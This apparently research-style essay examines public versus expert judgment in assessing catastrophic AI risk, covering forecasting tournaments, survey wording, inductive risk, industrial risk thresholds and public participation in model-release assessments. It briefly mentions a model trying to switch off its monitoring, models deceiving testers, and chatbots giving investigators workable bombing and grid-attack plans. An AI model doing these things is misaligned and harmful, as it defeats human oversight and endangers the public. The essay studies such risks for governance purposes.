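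Shared media and shared ignorance weaken this argument too. People who have learned about AI from the same sources may think about it in similar ways, and so get stuck at the same points, however many of them there are. A group will also stay stuck if getting further depends on knowing how a model could deceive its testers and nobody in the group knows this.

The model is better suited to identifying hazards. People can often see that a hazard is plausible once someone has described it, and a person with an unusual job may describe one that everyone else had missed. Cremer and Kemp also wanted the field to recruit researchers from a wider range of backgrounds, which doesn't require the public to be good at forecasting. Their reason was that the field covers many disciplines, but moral philosophers hold most of the top positions.

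### How accurate have public forecasts been?

The closest thing to a test is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' accuracy with that of educated members of the public.

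Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the gap between an average performer and one at about the third percentile. Specialists answering questions in their own field scored almost the same as superforecasters.

This comparison is between individuals, but the case for crowds depends on combining judgments. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If a public sample gained the same amount, its median forecast would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than the forecast of a typical participant working alone. The public might gain more, because less skilled forecasters may make more random errors, which tend to cancel out.

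A separate leaderboard from the same institute does compare group with group. It ranks AI models on forecasting questions and includes the median forecasts of a public sample and a group of superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the public ranked 22nd. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had 0.101. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Taking the median did not bring the public up to the level of the superforecasters, at least on these mostly short-term questions.

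The specialists and superforecasters predicted AI progress poorly. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
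| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result shows how a majority vote can go wrong. If the superforecasters had voted in 2022 on whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, nearly all of them would presumably have said no. Adding more voters with the same view would only have made the vote more certain to give the wrong answer.

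These forecasters were cautious about some new technologies but too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. No single correction would therefore have fixed their forecasts.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. The same problem applies to catastrophes, because a formula that always predicts no catastrophe will be right until one happens.

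The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy also did not show whose long-term views to trust. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find short-term questions that stand in for long-term outcomes. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

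The public's low score is therefore weak evidence that its view of the long-term risk is mistaken. But anyone who claims that large numbers of people can estimate that risk well has the burden of proof, and the only scored evidence counts against that claim. This evidence does not count against practitioners in the same way, because they can contribute without forecasting AI.

### What the public expects from AI

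The institute has collected forecasts from the public more regularly since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which surveyed 339 experts as well as superforecasters and the public. The public sample has about 1,400 members, many of whom had been unusually engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population.

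On most questions, the public expected slower AI progress than the experts did. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. To check whether careless answers from the public explained this gap, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

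Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 or later, but one from its eighth round already has a partial answer. The evaluator METR measures the longest software task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. When the round opened on 20 April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

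The public's forecast for the end of December was thus already too low in early May. The other two groups' forecasts were only slightly higher, and developers have released stronger models since then, so those forecasts were probably too low as well. The groups disagreed much more about the longer term. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

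Members of the public had also changed their minds less. In summer 2025 and again in the eighth round, the panel rated on a ten-point scale how much AI would matter to society by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. People who don't follow AI closely may not have heard about the progress that persuaded the others.

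In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, participants forecast whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but the median member of the public only 35%.

Nobody can yet say which group is right, but the public's expectation of slow progress may explain part of the gap. The institute asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median answer was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. If the experts are right that the risk is higher when progress is faster, people who underestimate progress will tend to underestimate the risk too.

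The public gave a lower figure even though it was less optimistic about AI. In the eighth round, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. People can distrust a technology and still think it unlikely to cause a disaster, so an assessor cannot infer the probability of a disaster from a poll about attitudes.

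### How the wording changes the answer

Even careful forecasters could misread one question in the panel's first round. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally presented as the probability that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

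Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens, while another might think there is a 25% chance that everyone will choose it and a 75% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 25% despite having very different expectations of AI. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had answered as if the question were about the chance of rapid progress.

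The institute corrected its wording in late 2025 but defended the question. Nobody will be able to prove in 2030 which scenario came true, so asking people to predict the panel's verdict gives researchers something they can score. That is a reasonable aim, but critics replied that the institute could have asked people directly what they expected and added a question about the panel. They also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress. The dispute concerns one of 18 questions and doesn't affect the panel's other findings, but it shows how easily a number that isn't a probability can be reported as one.

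Wording has a far larger effect when the probabilities are very small. In earlier research, the institute asked members of the public how likely humans were to become extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

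Either the examples or the change from percentages to odds could have caused this, and it hardly matters which. Someone with a settled view of the chance of extinction would not change it by a factor of 750,000 because a form presented the question differently. Most respondents probably had no such view and made up a number that looked sensible on the scale they were given. Averaging a larger sample would not fix this, because everyone in it would see the same form.

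Experts may be less affected, since many had already thought about the question, but they are probably not unaffected. The Delphi panel divided 100 percentage points among levels of severity, which makes it awkward to express a chance of one in a million. This may be another reason why the panel's estimates were so high.

### Do information and discussion improve the estimates?

People might give better answers after learning about the subject and hearing objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent about 35 minutes questioning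 him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This shift overstates the change, because 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

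Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Estimates had not depended noticeably on prior knowledge before the event, but afterwards people who had known less tended to give higher figures.

The audience was far from typical. Its median estimate was already 50% before anyone spoke, whereas the median among AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend a talk with such a title are self-selected, and that some may have felt pressure to report more concern afterwards. They surveyed people immediately after the talk, so the effect may have faded within a week. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker.

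A more basic problem is that nobody knows the right answer, so the survey can show that people changed their minds but not that they became more accurate. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers the other way. Under the diversity identity, a talk that pushes everyone in the same direction adds a shared error if the speaker is wrong, and averaging will not remove that error. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group, but Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

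Specialists also find it hard to learn from discussion. The 2022 tournament tested whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and few did. Participants in the smaller project, with groups at 20% and 0.12%, had the more useful task of finding questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk. Practitioners and other members of the public may well be able to help answer such questions even if they have no opinion on the year 2100.

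People may also do better when they compare risks than when they put a number on one. Once 2,065 people in a 2017 *Risk Analysis* study saw 12 environmental risks together, they ranked them much as experts did. Comparing risks takes less knowledge than estimating them. Someone might correctly rank air pollution above asteroids as a cause of death without knowing the probability of dying from either.

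This is encouraging for anyone who thinks the public's priorities are merely confused. But environmental risks are mostly familiar, and scientists have data on many of them, whereas the AI risks that Americans ranked in 2023 included emotional attachment to chatbots, which they put near the bottom. Agreement with experts is also a limited success, because if 2,065 people produce the same ranking, an assessor learns something about those people but nothing new about the risks.

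## Can the likelihood of a catastrophe be judged separately from how much risk to accept?

Where forecasting accuracy has been measured, specialists have done better than the public. It is therefore worth having specialists estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is and letting the public decide how much risk to accept. But the two judgments overlap, because some choices that go into an estimate depend on how bad an error would be, and some public fears rest on beliefs about facts.

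### The case for dividing the work

In 1983 the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* advised US agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. The best reason to do so is that people who want a particular decision tend to arrive at estimates that support it. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were far closer. Fear can distort estimates too, because someone who thinks that even a tiny chance of extinction is intolerable has a motive to say that the chance is large.

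Dividing the work also makes it clear who is responsible for what. Suppose a regulator allows a company to release a model because specialists put the risk of disaster at 1 in 10,000, and a disaster follows. An inquiry can ask whether the estimate was too low or the regulator's limit too loose. Those errors would be much harder to tell apart if a single committee had announced that the model was safe. Governments with different attitudes to AI can also all use the same estimate.

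### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner challenged the idea that scientists can judge a hypothesis without judging how much risk to accept. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner argued that how strong the evidence must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

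Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model tries to switch off its monitoring in fewer than 1% of tasks. If evaluators run 299 tasks and the model never tries, the developer can make the claim with 95% confidence, because a model that tried 1% of the time would get through all 299 without trying only about one time in 20. For 99.9% confidence, the evaluators would need 688 clean runs. Both figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The evaluators cannot work out from statistics alone which confidence level to require. Requiring 688 runs instead of 299 makes them less likely to pass a dangerous model, but it may hold up a harmless one. If the fault would only waste customers' time, 299 runs are probably enough.

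Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices raises the same problem with real data. Its result was imprecise, so two analysts could describe it differently and both be correct. One who assumes that a model is harmless until proven otherwise will report that the trial found no clear effect, while one who worries more about missing a real danger will report that it could not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chance of success.

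Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence supports that figure.

Heather Douglas gave the argument a more practical form in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples is a study of rats fed dioxin, the contaminant in the farmworkers' weedkiller. Three sets of pathologists examined the same liver slides over the years and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. A pathologist will tend to overstate the danger by calling every borderline slide cancerous, and to understate it by calling them all benign. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide whether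 a half-correct answer about a pathogen counts as dangerous help.

Jeffrey's reply still works for the larger choices, since evaluators can publish the result under both strict and lenient grading. They could hardly do this for every small choice in a long series of tests. Douglas argues that values may influence how much evidence scientists require, but are never themselves a reason to accept a claim. For example, a company's wish to launch a model is not evidence that the model is safe.

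### Definitions and verdicts

In *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*, Cairns argues that even if value judgements occur throughout technical work, giving the public a say in all of them is unnecessary and impractical. He distinguishes inductive risk from "ontic risk", the risk that comes with defining a category one way rather than another.

His example is the swine flu of 2009. The World Health Organization (WHO) had earlier described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". It dropped that condition in May 2009 and declared swine flu a pandemic in June, before anyone knew how deadly the virus was. The declaration triggered response plans that governments had written with the older meaning in mind, and the disease turned out to be mostly mild. The WHO's director-general made the decision after deliberating in private with a committee of 15 advisers.

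Cairns thinks the officials confused two judgements. Acting early against a virus of unknown severity was a reasonable response to inductive risk, but they then let that judgement change what "pandemic" meant, which he compares to a jury rewriting the law so that it can convict. Legislators, who answer to the public, define slander. A jury decides whether the evidence in one case is strong enough, and we would think its verdict illegitimate if it followed an opinion poll. The public still has considerable control over verdicts, because a jury can't properly convict anyone whose conduct falls outside the definition. Cairns concludes that if the public has a proper say in the definitions, scientists can apply them without consulting it each time. This would also save a great deal of work, since scientists apply definitions far more often than they change them.

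By this reasoning, the public should help to decide what counts as an AI catastrophe, and specialists could then judge whether a particular model makes such an event too likely. The definition matters because the experts in the 2026 Delphi study used one that included a loss of $100 billion, while other forecasters have used the death of a tenth of humanity. A developer that loosened its definition of a dangerous model after seeing the test results would repeat the WHO's mistake.

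The comparison with juries also suggests a larger role for the public than Cairns gives it. The law sets the standard of proof for juries. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials and a lower standard in most civil ones, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrong award of damages. The public could likewise help set a general standard for how strong the evidence must be before a developer may call a model safe. Courts also exclude jurors who have a stake in the case, whereas AI developers run many of the tests on their own models. Leaving the verdict to specialists is much easier to defend if they are independent.

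### What do people mean by "risk"?

Dividing the work also requires a way to tell the public's values from its mistakes. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarised a decade of research on how people judge risk. In one study, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. Yet both lay groups also gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an ordinary year, so they evidently meant something else by "risk". Slovic found that lay ratings depended on features such as dread, lack of control and the potential for a catastrophe, whereas the experts' ratings followed the death counts closely.

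These answers reflected factual beliefs as well as values. Many of the same people expected tens of thousands of deaths if a nuclear disaster occurred. Someone who fears nuclear power for that reason is making a factual claim, which may be wrong.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought much of what Slovic described was error. In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), he granted that some of the public's concerns deserve weight, such as whether a danger falls unfairly on the poor. But he argued that people often overestimate risks that come easily to mind, and ignore probability when a possible outcome frightens them. In one experiment he has used to support this, people said they would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the figures were $1 and $18. Sunstein therefore wanted officials to rely heavily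 on specialists and cost-benefit analysis.

Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They had surveyed about 1,800 Americans and found that people's cultural outlook, such as how far they favoured equality over hierarchy, predicted their beliefs about dangers like nuclear power and guns better than their education or income did. They argued that what Sunstein treated as miscalculation was partly a disagreement about how to live, and that handing such questions to experts would remove this disagreement from politics. Sunstein answered that governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes, whatever caused them.

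Kahan and colleagues' evidence seems to support both sides. If cultural outlook shapes what people believe about a danger, officials who dismiss those beliefs may be overlooking values that deserve consideration. But the beliefs are then also weaker evidence of how dangerous something is. This applies to experts' beliefs too, since experts have cultural outlooks of their own.

The contrast between experts and the public may be partly an artefact of the early research. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001) and found little good evidence that experts judge risks differently from other people, or more accurately. The expert group that had ranked nuclear power 20th had only 15 members, including a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, who could not have been specialists in all 30 hazards. Later studies often compared mostly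 male experts with a more mixed public, and men tend to rate risks lower than women do, whatever their training.

Rowe and Wright showed that the evidence was poor, but they did not show that the two groups are equally accurate. The forecasting results published since then are better evidence about accuracy, and they favour specialists. Newer surveys can also avoid the ambiguity in the word "risk". *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, reports a survey in which experts and American voters rated the likelihood and the impact of 18 AI risks separately.

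### Sizewell B and tolerable risk

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put numbers on acceptable risk because of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor proposed for the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, heard evidence from 1983 to 1985 and recommended in his 1987 report that the project go ahead. But he found that people had too little information to understand how officials decided that a reactor was safe enough, and wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. He asked HSE to publish guidelines. HSE published them in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), invited comments, and issued a revised version in 1992.

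| One person's risk of death per year | How the HSE used the figure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most a worker in any industry should face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most a member of the public should face from any large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

When a risk falls between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, a company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The HSE deliberately called such risks tolerable rather than acceptable, meaning that people would live with them for the sake of the activity's benefits, provided that somebody was keeping the risks under control.

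Public opinion influenced these numbers only indirectly. The HSE looked at risks that people already seemed to put up with, rather than asking a sample of people to choose a limit. It noted, for instance, that 1 in 1,000 was about the risk in the most dangerous jobs and 1 in 10,000 about the average risk of dying on the roads. This is a questionable way to find out what people want, since some may put up with a risk only because they have no alternative, such as a miner who cannot find other work. But once the HSE had published the figures and its reasons, anyone could dispute them. The nuclear regulator still uses 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as its limits for the public.

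Limits on one person's risk are unsuitable for a global catastrophe because they don't account for how many people could die at once. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be just within the limit for the public set by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but the expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year. Regulators therefore also set limits for accidents that kill many people. In 2001 the HSE proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance at a single industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

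Some of these limits reflect the concern with catastrophes that Slovic found among lay people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills 10 people may have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and one that kills 100 people at most 1 in 10 million. The second accident is ten times as deadly but must be a hundred times less likely. A regulator that cared only about the average number of deaths would allow it a probability of 1 in a million.

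### Risk thresholds for AI

According to Koessler and colleagues, AI companies had set capability thresholds, which limit what their models can do, but did not appear to have set limits on how much harm they would risk. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that capability thresholds were still the usual way of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A risk threshold would limit the risk directly. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend choosing risk thresholds first and using them to work out which capabilities are too dangerous. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use for deciding whether a model may go ahead.

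A company that has published its risk limit in advance can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it then has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a possible disaster to a different assessor, so that one person estimates how likely attackers are to obtain a pathogen and another how likely they are to release it. An assessor who sees only one step will find it harder to aim for a particular overall estimate.

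Setting a threshold includes deciding how to treat uncertainty. A regulator that is more worried about approving a dangerous model than about delaying a safe one can set a stricter limit, which leaves a margin of safety. The regulator then addresses part of the problem of inductive risk in a public rule, instead of leaving it all to evaluators in the laboratory. Evaluators would still have to classify borderline results, but they would know which kind of mistake the regulator most wanted to avoid.

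Copying a number from another industry will not settle how much AI risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* summarises a discussion held during the 2025 summit in Paris. Participants pointed out that frontier AI is new, changes quickly and has a vast range of uses, which makes its risks hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

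The HSE's 50-death limit applies to one industrial site, while the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast covers all the AI in the world. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI disaster by 2050, and such a disaster could be one that kills 50 people. Spread evenly, that chance is about 4% a year. This is 200 times the HSE's limit, but about the same as the combined risk from 200 sites that each just meet it. Whether AI is far over the limit or roughly within it therefore depends partly on whether the regulator sets a limit for each model, each company or the whole industry, and no forecaster can settle that.

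The choice of baseline is just as important. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers now consider only marginal risk, the amount a model adds to a baseline, and that they use different baselines. Suppose a rule lets each new model add 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of a disaster, compared with the models already on sale. Ten releases could then add one percentage point without any company breaking the rule.

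### Who do experts think should set the limit?

Specialists in AI policy do not seem to think the public's views should count most in setting thresholds, although that would follow if specialists were responsible for facts and the public for values. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

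The experts were less keen on input from the public (0.66) than from any other group listed, including academic and research institutions (1.43), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04). They were neutral about basing risk thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02), which is roughly what the HSE did, and somewhat in favour of basing them on expert opinion (0.63). Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to give useful input. This is a reasonable objection to asking the public how likely a catastrophe is, but a weaker objection to asking how much risk they would accept.

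Schuett and colleagues also report on an open consultation that the OECD held on its website alongside the survey. Only 45 people took part, and they were probably not typical members of the public. At least three had also answered the expert survey, and 11 recommended the paper by Koessler and colleagues when asked which publications on AI risk thresholds they had found useful. None of the consultation's six questions asked how much risk would be acceptable.

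*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers partly on whether they consult the public or regulators about what level of risk is acceptable, and at least one scored zero on this criterion. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the companies.

### How much catastrophic risk would the public accept?

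Most polls show only the general direction of public opinion. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It also found that 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. But most people do not seem to want the risk reduced to zero regardless of the trade-offs. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI, and 21% preferred the ban.

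*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a 2025 Australian survey that asked 933 people about specific levels of risk. Of the respondents, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. To cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% favoured delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

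These answers do not imply a single threshold. If the other half would accept the 1% risk, then at least 44% of the sample both expected AI to be as safe as flying and would accept a risk of catastrophe far greater than that of any flight. These views may be consistent, because the aviation question mentioned no benefit from taking a larger risk, whereas the later question offered an enormous one. What people will tolerate depends on what they get in return, as the HSE also assumed. But the answers may also depend on the wording, since a change of format moved the public's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000, as described in the last section. Researchers could test this by offering some respondents the same ten-year delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. If 80% still supported it, they would probably be expressing a general wish for caution rather than a view about 5%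 and 0.5%.

The 4,000-fold gap in Noetel's title also combines facts and values. Noetel compares commercial aviation's roughly 150 deaths a year with forecasters' estimates of AI risk, and likens the latter to five Dreamliners crashing every day, or about 600,000 deaths a year. But that figure is an average. The forecasters think there will probably be no such catastrophe this century, with a small chance of one that kills an enormous number of people. Treating the average as equivalent to daily plane crashes assumes that only the expected number of deaths matters. Many people in Slovic's studies would have rejected that assumption, and might well have considered the small chance of a catastrophe worse than the crashes.

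Even a reliable figure for public tolerance would not show whether people accept the risk that AI poses now. Noetel cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Half of the Australians would not accept a risk that high, even for very large benefits. But people may think the forecasters are wrong. In the 2026 forecasts, the American public gave a major AI disaster by 2050 little more than half the probability that experts did. Someone who goes on using AI without protest may be willing to take a 2% risk of catastrophe, or may not believe that the risk is that high. To find out which, a survey would have to ask separately how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept.

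## How could public input be built into the assessment of frontier AI?

The National Research Council's 1996 report *Understanding Risk* recommended that analysts and the people affected by a risk work in turns from the time someone first frames the question, rather than having specialists finish their estimate before the public decides how much risk to accept. AI developers do not assess their models this way, but the method could be adapted to a model release, and several writers proposed related schemes in 2026.

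### Analysis and discussion in turns

The council called its method the analytic-deliberative process. Analysis covers measurement, statistics and modelling, while deliberation means discussing what to study and what the results mean. The report's chapter *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* argues that deliberation also produces knowledge. A discussion may raise a consequence that the analysts left out. The analysts then measure it, and the group considers the result and may ask for more work.

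The chapter gives the example of chlorine in drinking water, which kills germs but reacts with natural organic matter to form chemicals that can cause cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had treated this as a trade-off between infection and cancer, to be settled by limiting the chemicals. Some members of a negotiating committee drawn from the main interest groups suggested removing the organic matter before adding chlorine. The committee asked for evidence and heard from 23 specialists. New data showed that protecting water sources would help but would not be enough, so the committee proposed both a limit on the chemicals and a rule on prevention, which nobody had expected at the start.

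When the public is consulted also matters. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, another chapter, describes a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio. Local people worried about accidents during start-up, shutdown and the delivery of waste by lorry. Analysts left these risks out at first and eventually added them, but they never dealt with several other concerns. Some neighbours, for instance, feared that if the government waited for test burns before completing its analysis, the owners would already have spent too much for it to refuse permission. Outsiders have the same reason to be suspicious of an AI developer that consults them only after training a model.

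The council's examples illustrate the method but do not prove that it works. The council acknowledged that many of the examples had never been carefully evaluated and that there was no agreed definition of success.

### One model release, step by step

*Implementing the New Approach*, the report's chapter on practicalities, describes repeated, wide-impact decisions, such as granting permits for power stations. Releasing an AI model is similar. Each decision can affect many people, but the decisions are alike enough that the organisers can settle much of the procedure once, review it periodically, and work out only what is new in each case.

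Suppose a developer is training a model that may be good at breaking into computer networks. Months before the planned release, the assessors show their list of hazards to a dozen people who run power grids, water plants and hospitals. The list covers criminals and hostile states. A grid operator points out that utilities will also install the model in their own control rooms, where it could send a wrong command without any attacker. The assessors add this to the list.

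Evaluators then build a simulated utility and let the model attack it 100 times. The model succeeds 40 times. The operators review the simulation, and one notices that it lacks the remote connection her equipment supplier uses for repairs. The evaluators add the connection, and the model succeeds in 70 of another 100 attempts. If she had seen only a finished report, she could have criticised the 40% figure but would have had no way to produce a better one.

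The assessors next estimate how likely a serious blackout is. Specialists who disagree give separate figures and explain why they differ. The assessors compare the range of figures with a risk threshold that a citizens' panel helped to set the year before. The panel also helped to set a rule for what happens when part of the range is above the threshold. After the release, the assessors can reopen any of these steps in response to reports from users and utilities.

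A process like this could go on indefinitely. The council recognised that people who benefit from delay may keep asking for more analysis. A competitor might do this before a developer's release, and the developer might do it after an incident to postpone an expensive repair. The council advised organisers to have participants agree in advance on how discussion will end, for example by a deadline or a majority vote. In this example, the assessors could give the operators two weeks to comment on the simulation, then publish any unresolved objections.

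The council also argued that consultation can save money, because a decision based on the wrong analysis can lead to long disputes, extra expense and even a defeat in court. This argument is less persuasive for AI, since people who object to a model's release have fewer ways to stop it than people who object to an incinerator. A developer may find it cheaper not to consult them unless a regulator or a customer requires it.

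### Four ways for outsiders to take part

The designs in this table would bring in different people at different steps, and an assessor could use all of them.

| Design | Who takes part | Step | What they could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario review | Practitioners such as grid operators and nurses | Hazard identification, exposure, vulnerability and parts of likelihood | Missing hazards and corrections to assumptions about workplaces | The developer may choose agreeable reviewers |
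| Incident reporting | Users, families and affected organisations | Hazard identification and exposure, after release | Failures that tests missed | Some disasters may give no earlier warning |
| Panel on thresholds | Citizens chosen by lot | Framing and acceptability | How much risk to accept, and for what benefit | Nobody may act on the result |
| Review of safety cases | Citizens chosen by lot, helped by independent specialists | The whole argument | Missing steps and unanswered objections | Members cannot check technical or secret evidence themselves |

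Scenario review is the most direct way to use practitioner knowledge. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, posing as would-be attackers, got workable plans from four leading chatbots for bombing a target and for attacking the electricity grid, spending less than 12 hours on each plan. Grid engineers are best placed to judge whether a plan to attack the grid would really work, but they would have to see it. The assessor could show it to a few engineers who had passed background checks and ask others only about single steps, such as how long it takes to replace a transformer.

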